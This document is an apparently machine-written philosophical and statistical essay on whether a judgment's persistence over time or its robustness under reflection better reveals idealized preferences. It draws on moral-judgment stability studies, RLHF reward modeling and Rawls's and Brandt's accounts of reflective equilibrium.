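# Persistence over Time and Stability under Reflection as Tests of Idealized Preferences

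## Two tests for whether a judgment shows what someone values

People's judgments about what is good, fair or worth choosing are the usual evidence for what they value. Philosophers rely on them, and so do engineers who train AI systems on human ratings. Some judgments are better evidence than others, and there are two common ways to test them. One is to ask again later and see whether the answer is the same. The other is to give the person more information, the opposing arguments and a chance to reconsider, and see whether the answer changes. An answer that stays the same over time can still change after this kind of reflection.

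Yvain's *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* (2011), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an imaginary man called Bob whose judgments persist over time but probably would not survive reflection. Asked for a fair punishment for a homeless man who steals $1,000, Bob says ten years in prison. Later, when he has forgotten the question, he hears about a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000 and suggests five years. After he has forgotten both cases, he is asked about them again and gives the same answers. He then sees the two sentences side by side. He could defend them by saying that poor people deserve harsher penalties than rich people. Yvain thinks it more likely that Bob would admit to prejudice and from then on give the larger theft more jail time.

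Before Bob compared the two cases, his answers had stayed the same over time, but he had not yet tested them by reflection. His forgetting made the repeat questions a fair check, since he couldn't recite his earlier answers. It also kept him from considering the two cases together, and so from making the one observation that would have undermined his answers.

Readers of the post offered other explanations for Bob's answers. One reader pictured the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the manager sitting at a spreadsheet, in which case the ten years punish violence as well as theft. Another suggested that a million dollars seems small next to a hedge fund, while a thousand seems large next to a homeless man. On reflection, Bob might look at both numbers and keep them if the thief really did use a gun, but he probably wouldn't if the hedge fund merely made a million dollars look small.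 His repeated answers fit all these explanations equally well.

An experiment with real people has produced something close to Bob's reversal. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, recruited 1,035 citizens eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas. Each participant judged one legal case alone, then judged a case about a different kind of harm while comparing it with the first. In one pair, the first case involved a child who went to hospital after a childproof safety cap failed, and the other involved a company that sold repainted cars as new. Many participants set punitive damages, the money a court makes a defendant pay as punishment. Across three cases of physical injury, the median award was $1 million when people judged the injury alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial harm. Awards for the financial harms did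 not change significantly.

Sunstein and colleagues conclude that people who judge cases in isolation produce a pattern they would reject if they saw all of it, and that such inconsistencies can last indefinitely unless someone makes a special effort to compare the cases. In the experiment, different people gave the isolated and comparative figures for any one case, and nobody answered again weeks later. The experiment is therefore good evidence that comparison changes judgments, but weaker evidence that a particular person would abandon a settled judgment, as Bob does.

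### From first reactions to idealized preferences

A *preference*, in the plainest sense, ranks one option above another, such as tea over coffee or a ten-year sentence over a two-year one. Bob seems to have preferences about sentencing, and Yvain grants that one could probably write them as an equation, with terms for the amount stolen, the criminal's net worth, how much Bob has eaten in the past six hours and whether his local team won. But Bob would be horrified by the equation and, given the choice, would undergo brain surgery to get rid of it. Yvain would therefore rather call it a tendency, and comes close to using the word "preference" only for tendencies that have survived Bob's attempt to reconcile them with one another. Whichever word one uses, a formula that predicts Bob's answers can differ from anything he endorses.

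The political philosopher John Rawls calls a judgment *considered* if a person makes it with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge well. Such judgments deserve more trust than first reactions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this means the person is reasonably well informed, is not scared or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose from the result. A very hungry Bob would arguably fail these conditions, but a calm, well-fed and disinterested Bob might meet them and still answer ten and five. Someone can meet all three conditions and still be confidently and badly wrong, so Rawls treats considered judgments as a starting point.

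Starting from these judgments, the person looks for general principles that would explain them, finds that some judgments and principles clash, and revises whichever seems less defensible in light of arguments and background beliefs. *Reflective equilibrium* is the state in which judgments, principles and background beliefs support one another. Bob's two sentences clash with the principle that a larger theft deserves a longer sentence. He can change the sentences or qualify the principle to account for violence, and the method does not determine in advance which he should revise. People do a rough version of this whenever they check a moral opinion against their opinions about similar cases. Philosophers usually accept that a new argument may disturb the equilibrium, but many writers on LessWrong use the phrase for a final state, reached after a person has considered every argument.

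An *idealized preference* is what a person would prefer if their information, reasoning or imagination were improved in some specified way. Philosophers disagree about which improvements count, but they agree that the preference is hypothetical. Bob, for example, has an idealized preference about sentencing even if nobody ever shows him his two numbers together.

First reactions are easier to obtain than idealized preferences, but they can misrepresent what a person values. Sometimes the person lacks a relevant fact. A patient who asks for a pill without knowing that it reacts badly with another medicine wants to get well, and a doctor who simply hands it over has misread the request. Reactions can also be accidents of a person's background. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who describes what people happen to accept as "fraught with idiosyncrasy and vulnerable to vagaries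 of history and personality". And people would disown some of their reactions. If a court adopted Bob's sentences of ten and five years out of respect for his values, it would be enforcing something he regards as a prejudice.

Sunstein and colleagues themselves, however, question whether a consistent system of moral intuitions underlies people's answers, since the evidence suggests that people construct many preferences on the spot. If so, reflection may create a new preference when it seems to uncover an old one. The legal scholar Mark Kelman went further and questioned how much coherence matters, a challenge that Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues address in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* Neither doubt is a reason to favor Bob's first answers, but together they mean that coherence alone is a poor reason to prefer the later answer to the earlier one.

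### How a value learner uses labels

A *value learner* is an AI system or training method that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or statements. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, engineers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they ask people to pick the better of two answers the model gave to the same prompt. Each recorded choice is a label, and the engineers fit these labels with a *reward model*, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. Third, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. AI models now supply many of the comparisons, although Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human preference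 data as a competitive advantage.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person picks $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, because only the differences between scores matter.

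Now suppose Bob works as a labeler. One day he compares two draft recommendations for the homeless thief and picks ten years over two. Another day he compares two drafts for the hedge fund manager and picks five years over fifteen. The reward model learns to score his choice higher in each case. Each comparison concerns two answers to one prompt, so no label compares the thief's sentence with the manager's, and the data contain no contradiction. If Bob makes the same choices again a month later, the new labels push the scores further in the same direction. If he reconsiders and reverses himself, the standard model cannot represent that he reconsidered. It treats every choice as a noisy reading of fixed underlying scores, so it gives his old and new labels equal weight. Lambert describes the same mismatch more generally, noting that reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function while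 human preferences drift.

The dataset in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows the procedure on a small scale. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The chatbot wrote one answer with access to stored facts about the person and the other without. After quality checks, the dataset contained 821 judgments from 87 participants. A reward model fitted to the clear-cut preferences correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by people who were not in its training data.

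People usually give labels of this kind during a conversation with a model or right after it, often before they have acted on an answer, checked its claims or seen the consequences (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*). Many products, for example, put a thumbs-up button directly under the reply.

One reason is the extra effort. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), annotators made their choices, then watched replays of their sessions and explained their reasoning aloud. These explanations helped an AI model predict an annotator's choices more than any other extra data the researchers gathered, but they took more effort to collect. Slower judging is also not always more accurate. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the median comparison took 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 minutes for scoring with a written list of criteria, and the comparisons better recovered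 the quality differences that the researchers had built into the material.

The training schedule also favors quick labels. Lambert explains that engineers want labels on outputs from the model they are training, or from a close relative, because each model's outputs have different tendencies. Data companies deliver the labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks in a typical contract, and data that doesn't make it into the training pipeline in time often becomes outdated. A label that arrives two months late may well be for a model that the engineers have already replaced.

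An immediate judgment can still be careful. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) spent about seven minutes choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. They were clearly thinking about the choice, but they could not draw on anything that happened afterwards.

Researchers sometimes repeat a question to check whether people give the same answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked as strong but only 58.6% of the slight ones, so the researchers set the slight preferences aside as too inconsistent to use. This already treats repetition over time as a filter for good data, and Bob's sentencing labels would pass it because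 he would repeat every one.

### Four properties of a judgment

*Persistence* means that a person gives the same judgment at a later time, whatever happened in between. Bob's judgments of ten and five years persist, but nobody had challenged him and he had forgotten the question. Persistence is called *inertia* when it is due only to the lack of any challenge or occasion to reconsider.

*Robustness under reflection* means that a judgment would stay the same after competent engagement with further information, argument and reconsideration. A judgment can have or lack this property before anyone checks. If Yvain is right about how Bob reacts, Bob's two sentences were never robust, even during the months when he kept repeating them before he saw them together.

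*Resistance* means that a judgment stays the same when someone challenges it, for whatever reason. A more stubborn Bob might glance at the two numbers, say that he knows what he thinks, and change the subject. His judgment would have resisted the challenge without his engaging with it. Resistance is *entrenchment* when it comes from habit, early learning, identity or selective attention, and the merits of the judgment play no part.

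*Responsiveness to reasons* means that a judgment would have changed if the relevant considerations had pointed the other way. Suppose Bob sees both numbers and keeps the ten years because, he says, the homeless man threatened a cashier with a gun. Bob then learns that the man in fact picked up an unattended bag. If he now shortens the sentence, his judgment depended on the gun. If he still wants ten years, and would want them whatever the man had done, he was using the gun as an excuse.

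These definitions leave three questions for anyone trying to learn what people value. Which of the properties do reflective equilibrium and the accounts of idealized preference require of a judgment? Which can a value learner measure from the choices, ratings and statements it receives? What does waiting days or weeks to collect a rating again add to the original label?

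## Persistence over time: what it is and how it is measured

Write $J(t)$ for the answer a person gives to a fixed question at time $t$. The judgment persists over an interval $d$ if

$$J(t+d) = J(t).$$

Bob satisfies this equation. So does someone who reads about criminal sentencing during the interval and arrives at the same number again, or someone who changes his mind on Tuesday and changes it back on Thursday.

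To apply the definition, a researcher has to choose the question, the interval, and how close two answers must be to count as the same. The last choice can change the result a great deal. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) put six dilemmas to the same people in three waves, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone can save five people by causing the death of one. In one, a bystander can push a switch to divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. In another, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a sixth and using the organs. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names between waves to make the stories harder to recognize.

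The comparison of the first two waves covers 288 people. On an average dilemma, 49% of them gave a different number the second time, and those who did moved by nearly two points. Only 14% crossed the midpoint, and these reversals averaged 3.6 points. About 11% more moved onto or off the midpoint. Reversals were most common on the gas dilemma (20%) and least common on the surgeon dilemma (8%). Across all six dilemmas, only 5% of participants repeated every number exactly, but 46% never crossed the midpoint. Judgments therefore persisted about half the time or about six times in seven, depending on what counts as the same answer.

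### Test-retest correlation

Psychologists usually summarize this kind of data with a *test-retest correlation*, the correlation between people's scores on the first occasion and their scores on the second. A value of 1 means that a straight line through the first scores predicts the second ones perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found an average of 0.66 across the six dilemmas, slightly below the 0.70 conventionally considered adequate. An earlier study by Helzer and colleagues also found 0.66, after averaging each person's answers over five dilemmas, and described the judgments as "highly consistent". But in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data, which had the same average correlation, one answer in seven switched sides within about a week.

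A correlation is also an imperfect measure of persistence. If every participant moved one point toward "should not do it", the correlation would be 1 even though nobody had repeated an answer. And because a test-retest correlation describes a group, it can't be calculated for Bob's view of one theft.

The larger difficulty is that two different things can lower it. One is *measurement error*: a person misreads the question, clicks the wrong number or is tired that day, while their opinion stays where it was. The other is a real change of opinion. Let *reliability* be the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences in their opinions at the time, and let *stability* be the correlation between their real opinions on the two occasions. If the errors are random, the test-retest correlation is the product of the two:

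$$r_{12} = \text{reliability} \times \text{stability}.$$

A correlation of 0.66 could therefore come from unchanging opinions measured badly or, equally, from opinions that changed a good deal and were measured perfectly. Two waves give one equation with two unknowns, the question's reliability and the opinions' stability, so adding participants would not separate them. Valera explains in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* that a retest after a few days can also give too high a correlation because people remember their earlier answers.

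The repeated chatbot comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* have the same limitation, because we cannot determine from two rounds of choices how many switches were slips and how many were changes of mind.

### Separating error from change with a third wave

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third wave can separate the two, given some assumptions. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, set out his model. Each answer is a "true score" plus a random error. The errors have nothing to do with the true scores or with one another, and the question is equally reliable in every wave. The first opinion affects the third only by way of the second. Writing $\rho$ for the reliability (Hout and Hastings write it as a square) and $s_{12}$ and $s_{23}$ for the two stabilities, the three correlations are

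$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}\, s_{23}.$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad s_{12} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{23}}, \qquad s_{23} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{12}}.$$

Real change accumulates, so opinions should differ more after two intervals than after one. Random error doesn't grow with the interval, so it lowers all three correlations equally. If $r_{13}$ is about as high as the other two, error explains most of the disagreement between measurements, but if it is much lower, people's opinions have changed.

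Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found $r_{12} = 0.66$ and $r_{23} = 0.74$ but did not report $r_{13}$. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that it was 0.60. Then the reliability is $0.66 \times 0.74 / 0.60$, or about 0.81. The stability is $0.60/0.74$, about 0.81, over the first interval and $0.60/0.66$, about 0.91, over the second. On these figures roughly a fifth of the variation in answers was noise, and opinions also moved, more in the first week than in the second. Other values of $r_{13}$ give quite different pictures:

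| Assumed $r_{13}$ | Reliability | Stability, wave 1 to 2 | Stability, wave 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the question measures opinion with almost no error, and people changed their minds a lot. In the bottom row, people's opinions stopped changing after the second wave. A researcher with data from only the first two waves could not tell these situations apart.

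Valera gives a real example of a low correlation that mostly reflects change. He tested 74 adults' knowledge before a three-day course on family planning, immediately after it, and six months later. The first two sets of scores correlated at only 0.59. All three sets together gave an estimated reliability of 0.98 and a stability of 0.60 from the first test to the second. The test was reliable, and the scores shifted because people learned different amounts from the course.

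*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor violations of the method's assumptions can bias its estimates a lot, and that the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample. Hout and Hastings applied the model to 265 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using waves from 2006, 2008 and 2010. One question had an estimated reliability of 10.0, when the maximum possible is 1. They also found suspiciously low reliabilities for questions about employment, and they suspect the recession was the cause. Someone who had a job in 2006 and lost it by 2008 may have been more likely to be working again in 2010 than someone who was already out of work in 2006. Employment in 2006 then helps predict employment in 2010 even when employment in 2008 is known, which raises $r_{13}$ and makes real job losses look like errors in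 the survey.

Opinions can do the same thing. Suppose a person accepts an argument in the second wave, finds a flaw in it, and returns to their first view by the third. If enough people do this, $r_{13}$ rises and the estimated reliability falls, so the formula counts each person's two thoughtful changes of mind as noise.

A fixed bias has the opposite effect. Heise's "true score" is whatever part of an answer carries over from one wave to the next, and it need not be accurate or fair. Suppose a thousand people like Bob each add their own fixed number of years to the sentence of any poor thief. If they make no random errors and never reconsider, their reliability and stability are both 1. The survey's vocabulary quiz is a milder case with real data. Only 21% of respondents knew the hardest of its ten words, but people who got it wrong tended to get it wrong again, and Hout and Hastings rank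 it as the third most reliable.

### Why people's answers to the dilemmas changed

Better statistics can show that opinions changed, but not why. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong wanted to know whether people had changed their answers in light of reasons, since a philosopher has little cause to worry about that kind of instability. They looked for evidence of this in three ways, using the third wave, which 241 people completed properly.

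The researchers first checked whether the changes lasted. People who had changed their response to a dilemma between the first two waves had 3.11 times the odds of changing it between the second and third, compared with people who had not. For reversals, the odds ratio was 4.94. They concluded that the changes did not generally persist, which counts against the idea that reasons had produced them.

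An odds ratio can make this pattern look stronger than it is, though. In the second interval, 43% of answers shifted and 12% reversed. Roughly calculated, those rates suggest that somewhat more than half of the people who shifted once shifted again, but only about a third of those who reversed did so again, so most reversals seem to have lasted another week. Some of the pattern may also come from people who are close to the midpoint on a particular dilemma, because small errors will move their answers back and forth across it more easily than the answers of people with firm views.

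Rehren's master's thesis on the same data, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), also examines the direction of the changes. A one-point move in the first interval went with a move of about 0.39 points the other way in the second. If opinions never moved and every answer contained a fresh random error of the same typical size, this figure would be about −0.5, because an answer that was too high in the second wave would inflate the first change and deflate the next. If every change were a lasting step with no error, it would be about 0. The observed −0.39 is much nearer to the noise case, although people who reconsidered and went back to their first answer would also produce a negative figure. It also implies an $r_{13}$ of roughly 0.61 to 0.67, a little above the 0.60 assumed earlier.

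The thesis contains another hint that much of the instability is noise. Rehren reanalyzed data from 127 people who had rated short moral statements, such as that people should avoid disgusting acts even if they harm no one. Over two and a half years, between 44% and 51% of these ratings shifted and between 13% and 20% crossed the midpoint, depending on the type of statement. Those rates are close to the ones for the dilemmas after about a week. If most of the shifts were real changes of mind, one would expect far more of them after two and a half years than after a week. However, the questions were different, and people may hold steadier views about general statements than about specific dilemmas.

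Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether reflective people changed more. They measured open-mindedness, enjoyment of hard thinking, and the ability to override a tempting wrong answer. None of these predicted shifts, and the last two only weakly predicted reversals, in opposite directions. I would not put much weight on these results, for reasons that are easier to explain with another study.

 

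In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) followed 137 students through a moral philosophy course and compared them with 62 students who did not take it. The course changed students' views on issues such as eating meat and reparations for slavery. The students whose views changed were those who came to rely less on intuition. Those who came to rely more on deliberation grew more confident, but their views did not change more. Reflective people may therefore respond to reasons without changing their answers more often than others, so the weak results from the three scales are little evidence either way.

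Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study. Nearly half (46.5%) said they had, and 16.2% of participants said that this had changed their mind about at least one dilemma. Those who reported a change of mind accounted for about 17% of the shifts in the first interval and 16% in the second, and for about 19% of the reversals in each. That is roughly their share of the sample, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. Some of them had not changed any rating. These self-reports may be unreliable, because the questions covered the dilemmas as a group and came at the end of the study, and people are often wrong about the causes of their own judgments. Still, if thought and discussion had caused most of the changes, more people would probably have noticed.

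Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong do not settle what did cause them, but they suggest measurement error and passing influences such as tiredness, alcohol, mood or a bad smell in the room.

### Stable choices and stable rules in kidney allocation

A person can also give different answers while applying the same rule. Suppose someone weighs a patient's age against time on a waiting list and finds two patients almost tied. They might pick one patient on Monday and the other on Wednesday without changing how much weight they give either factor. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tried to measure the choices and the rule separately in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025).

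The study's participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, the years of life they stood to gain, their past violent crimes and their time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 pairs, and people could take part in up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in a new order each time. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions.

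*Response stability* is the share of times a person picked their usual choice when a repeated pair came up. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient in eight of them scores 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when some facts favored one patient and some favored the other. People who took longer to answer had slightly less stable responses.

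To measure *model stability*, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then used the models from two sessions to predict choices for 10,000 random pairs, and measured how far the agreement between the predictions exceeded chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but only weakly (correlation of −0.12).

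The two measures have a correlation of 0.65, probably in part for a statistical reason. Sixty choices are not many for estimating eight weights, so a person who chooses erratically will get different estimates each session even if their underlying priorities never change. The decline over time is better evidence of real change, because random error alone would not grow with the interval between sessions.

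Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure and found three patterns. The 147 people who were stable on both measures, and the 49 with stable responses but unstable models, relied increasingly on the one fact that mattered most to them. The 55 with unstable responses but stable models kept weighing many facts in much the same way. The 153 who were unstable on both kept changing how much weight they gave different facts. They also answered faster than the group of 55, which may mean they deliberated less.

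The differences matter for a value learner. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For the unstable group, predictions further into the future were usually less accurate.

But we cannot tell from the choices which changes a system should follow. The people who drifted toward a simpler rule may have grown tired of comparing eight facts and fallen back on one, in which case their earlier choices are the better guide. Or they may have gradually worked out what they cared about, in which case their later choices are. Both explanations predict the same sequence of choices. It is equally unclear why others went on weighing many facts. They may have had no settled view yet, or they may have thought that each case deserved its own careful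 judgment.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Collecting reasons would help, but their data suggest it would leave some questions unresolved. Among participants who finished all five sessions, those with the most stable responses tended to say they had weighed more facts than their choices showed.

### Whether a lasting change is a reasoned one

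When reasons are hard to observe, it is tempting to infer them from how long a change lasts. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) used a version of this inference. In the study, 195 people judged a series of short stories. The last story was the surgeon's dilemma, in which a surgeon could kill one patient to save several others, for one group and a story with no moral content for the other. Everyone then rated the principle that in life-or-death situations, you should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Most people think the surgeon should not kill the patient, which conflicts with this principle. The group that had just judged the surgeon agreed with the principle less than the other group did. When 67 people came back about six hours later, the gap between the groups was still there, at 0.59 standard deviations compared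 with 0.79 at first.

Horne and colleagues reasoned that a wish to look consistent, or the emotional effect of a gruesome story, would have worn off after six hours, so the change was probably genuine. Six hours is a short test, but the reasoning is sensible. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite the study for a different claim, that changes people make *in light of reasons* should last. A change can be genuine without being reasoned, as when someone comes to dislike a politician after months of seeing unflattering photographs of him.

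The idea that reasons make opinions last goes back at least to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which run away unless tied down. He says true opinions are useful while they stay, but they do not stay long unless a person "makes them fast with causal reasoning" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation), that is, works out why they are true. They then become knowledge and remain.

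Socrates is describing someone who understands why an opinion is true. A participant who has heard one decent argument about a gas leak has much less understanding to keep their opinion stable. Even if Socrates is right that such understanding makes opinions stable, an opinion may be stable because of something other than reasons.

A reasoned change can fail to last in at least two ways. First, a person may forget the reason. Suppose a friend persuades you that the bystander should not push the switch, because the worker in the small room was never in danger until someone put him there. Two weeks later you have forgotten the argument, the dilemma strikes you as it did at first, and you give your old answer. Second, a person may find a better reason. You remember your friend's argument, but you have since decided that five deaths outweigh it. In either case, your answers in three waves would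 be push, don't push, push, and the reversal would count as evidence that your first change was not reasoned, even though it was.

Changes made without good reasons can also last. If the participants in the kidney study simplified their rule because they were bored, the simplification still lasted across sessions. Bob might drift from eight years to ten for the homeless thief because his local paper starts printing more photographs of homeless suspects, and then stay at ten for the rest of his life.

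In a second experiment, Horne and colleagues asked some participants about the principle only after the delay. Those who had judged the surgeon earlier in the day still agreed with the principle less than the comparison group did. The researchers think these people probably did not recall the dilemma when they gave their ratings. If so, the change outlasted the memory of what had prompted it, and participants asked for their reasons that evening might have given none, or the wrong ones.

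Lasting is therefore some evidence that a change was reasoned, but only to the extent that reasoned changes last more often than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of reasoned changes and 60% of unreasoned ones last a week. Suppose also that 19% of reversals were reasoned, which is the share that came from people who reported changing their minds. Learning that a reversal lasted then raises the probability that it was reasoned from 19% to about 24%, and learning that it did not last lowers it to about 10%. With these numbers, the inference Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong draw from changes that did not last is stronger than the inference from changes that did, but neither comes close to establishing whether a particular change was reasoned.

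They suggest testing this more directly by giving people arguments against their own answers between waves and seeing whether the answers change. By controlling both the arguments and the time between waves, researchers can begin to separate persistence over time from resistance to challenge.

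## What idealized-preference accounts require of further reflection

Anyone who tests a judgment by challenging it has to choose the challenges, and the choice affects the result. A little notation makes this explicit. Let $J$ be a judgment and let $r$ be an *input*, such as a fact, an argument, a comparison with another case or a vivid description. Let $F(J, r)$ be the judgment a person ends up with after starting from $J$ and engaging competently with $r$. Then $J$ is robust over a set of inputs $R$ if

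$$F(J, r) = J \quad \text{for every } r \text{ in } R.$$

A weaker version requires the judgment to survive only a stated share of the inputs, perhaps 90%.

Whether a preference counts as robust depends on what $R$ contains. Take the patient who asks for a pill that reacts badly with another medicine. The request stands if the patient learns only that the pill contains a certain ingredient, or only that this ingredient reacts with the other medicine, but it changes if the patient learns both facts. The request is therefore robust if $R$ contains the two facts separately, but not if $R$ also contains the pair.

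Another problem with the weaker version is that a tester can pad $R$ with irrelevant facts. Bob's ten-year sentence for the homeless thief would probably not survive a comparison with the five years he gave the manager. But if $R$ contains that comparison and ninety-nine facts about the weather on the day of the theft, his sentence survives 99% of $R$. Researchers who sample challenges have the same problem, because their result depends on the collection they sample from.

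The word "competently" excludes the case in which stubborn Bob changes the subject, since his unchanged answer then gives no evidence about $F$. The order of inputs can matter too, since an early argument may change how people hear a later one. A complete account of robustness must therefore specify the contents of $R$, the standard of competence and the order of presentation. Philosophers have specified these in quite different ways.

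### What Rawls meant by a stable judgment

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, starts by defining a competent judge. The judge must have normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world and the facts of the case, and be able to imagine each of the conflicting interests as if it were their own. The judge must also be reasonable, which includes looking for reasons on both sides, allowing for their own prejudices and being willing to reconsider given new evidence or reasons. Rawls deliberately leaves the judge's conclusions out of the definition. He wants to support moral principles by showing that competent judges already follow them, and the argument would be circular if he had picked the judges for their principles.

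Rawls then sets seven conditions on the judgments themselves. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the decision and must not stand to gain from it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests. The judge must have looked carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak, and must feel certain of the answer. The judgment must be stable. The judge must not have reached it by consciously applying ethical principles, because Rawls wants to use the judgment to test such principles.

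Rawls's requirement that judgments be "stable" covers agreement between people as well as agreement over time, and only the judgments of competent people count. There must be evidence that competent judges "at other times and at other places" have decided similar cases in the same way. He gives two examples of instability. In one, competent judges decide one way one day and another way the next. In the other, a third of them decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and the rest don't know.

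Rawls defends the condition on the grounds that it seems unreasonable to be confident in a judgment if competent people disagree about it. This supports requiring agreement between people, and also agreement over time if a person's earlier self can count as another competent judge. But if someone has not thought about a case since last year, their agreement with their earlier self adds little evidence, because both judgments come from the same reflection.

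Bob's sentences would fail Rawls's conditions, however often he repeated them, because nobody else has confirmed them and the cases are hypothetical. Rawls rules out hypothetical cases because he wants familiar problems that people have had a chance to think about. He would have excluded the gas leak, the surgeon and the pairs of kidney patients for the same reason. A judgment that meets all seven conditions still counts only as evidence. Rawls then looks for principles that would yield the same decisions if someone applied them consistently.

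### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls filters the judgments that go into reflection, allowing people to discard any they make with hesitation. This filter can do harm, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull toward equality and liberty. If this person starts only from confident judgments, the faint ones drop out before any argument could strengthen them. But admitting every passing reaction adds noise.

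Rawls distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium by what a person must consider to reach them. In a *narrow* equilibrium, the person considers only principles that already fit their judgments fairly well, and smooths out a few irregularities. $R$ is then small and contains little that challenges those judgments. A *wide* equilibrium requires the person to consider every principle they might plausibly accept, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments. These arguments include thought experiments and may draw on psychology, economics or theories of what a person is. Any judgment is open to revision, even convictions against racial discrimination and religious intolerance, which Rawls calls "provisional fixed points".

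By 1975 Rawls was describing the goal as a view that "would survive the rational consideration of all feasible conceptions and all reasonable arguments". This is nearly the definition of robustness, with every reasonable argument in $R$. Beisbart and Brun (2024) quote the passage in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* and worry that it makes the method uninformative. Few people would deny that one should hold the view that survives all good arguments, but the description doesn't explain what to do when a judgment and an argument conflict, which is the difficult part.

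Beisbart and Brun think a theory of reflective equilibrium should answer this by describing how judgments and principles ought to fit together and how to adjust them, without also listing which intuitions people can trust. That depends partly on evidence about how intuitions arise, so they would include such evidence in the process and let people revise it like everything else. On their approach, people can use the inputs in $R$ to challenge even the standard of competence.

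Some additions to $R$ do not test anything. Suppose Bob defends his ten-year sentence with a theory that poor thieves are especially dangerous, and he believes the theory only because he feels that poor thieves deserve long sentences. The theory agrees with his judgment only because it restates it. The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed an independence constraint to exclude such cases: the judgments that support a background theory should be different from the ones the theory is meant to help justify. Some critics find the constraint superfluous, because anyone who invented their background beliefs in this way would not be following the method. But people can reason in circles without noticing, and Bob might well be sincere.

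A new argument can upset even a wide reflective equilibrium, and Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every argument. He compared his own theory of justice with a few familiar rivals and claimed only to have moved closer to that ideal.

### Preferences under better information

Richard Brandt objected that if a person's moral convictions have no independent support, making them consistent only produces a consistent set of fictions. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed instead to test desires against facts, through a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. A person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a time when it can affect the desire. This information includes logic and whatever the science of the day and publicly available evidence support. Nobody may use praise, threats, prestige or moral language to push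 the person in one direction. A desire is rational in Brandt's sense if and only if it survives this procedure.

Brandt insisted on repetition because he drew on the psychology of conditioning, in which people learn to want or fear things by association and can unlearn the association through repeated exposure. Someone who went hungry as a child may still crave large savings at sixty. Learning once that their bank balance is sufficient might not change this, but picturing that balance week after week, along with what more money would and would not buy, might weaken the craving. In the notation above, each of Brandt's inputs is a whole course of exposures. He accepted that some deeply learned desires would survive such a course, and he counted them as rational.

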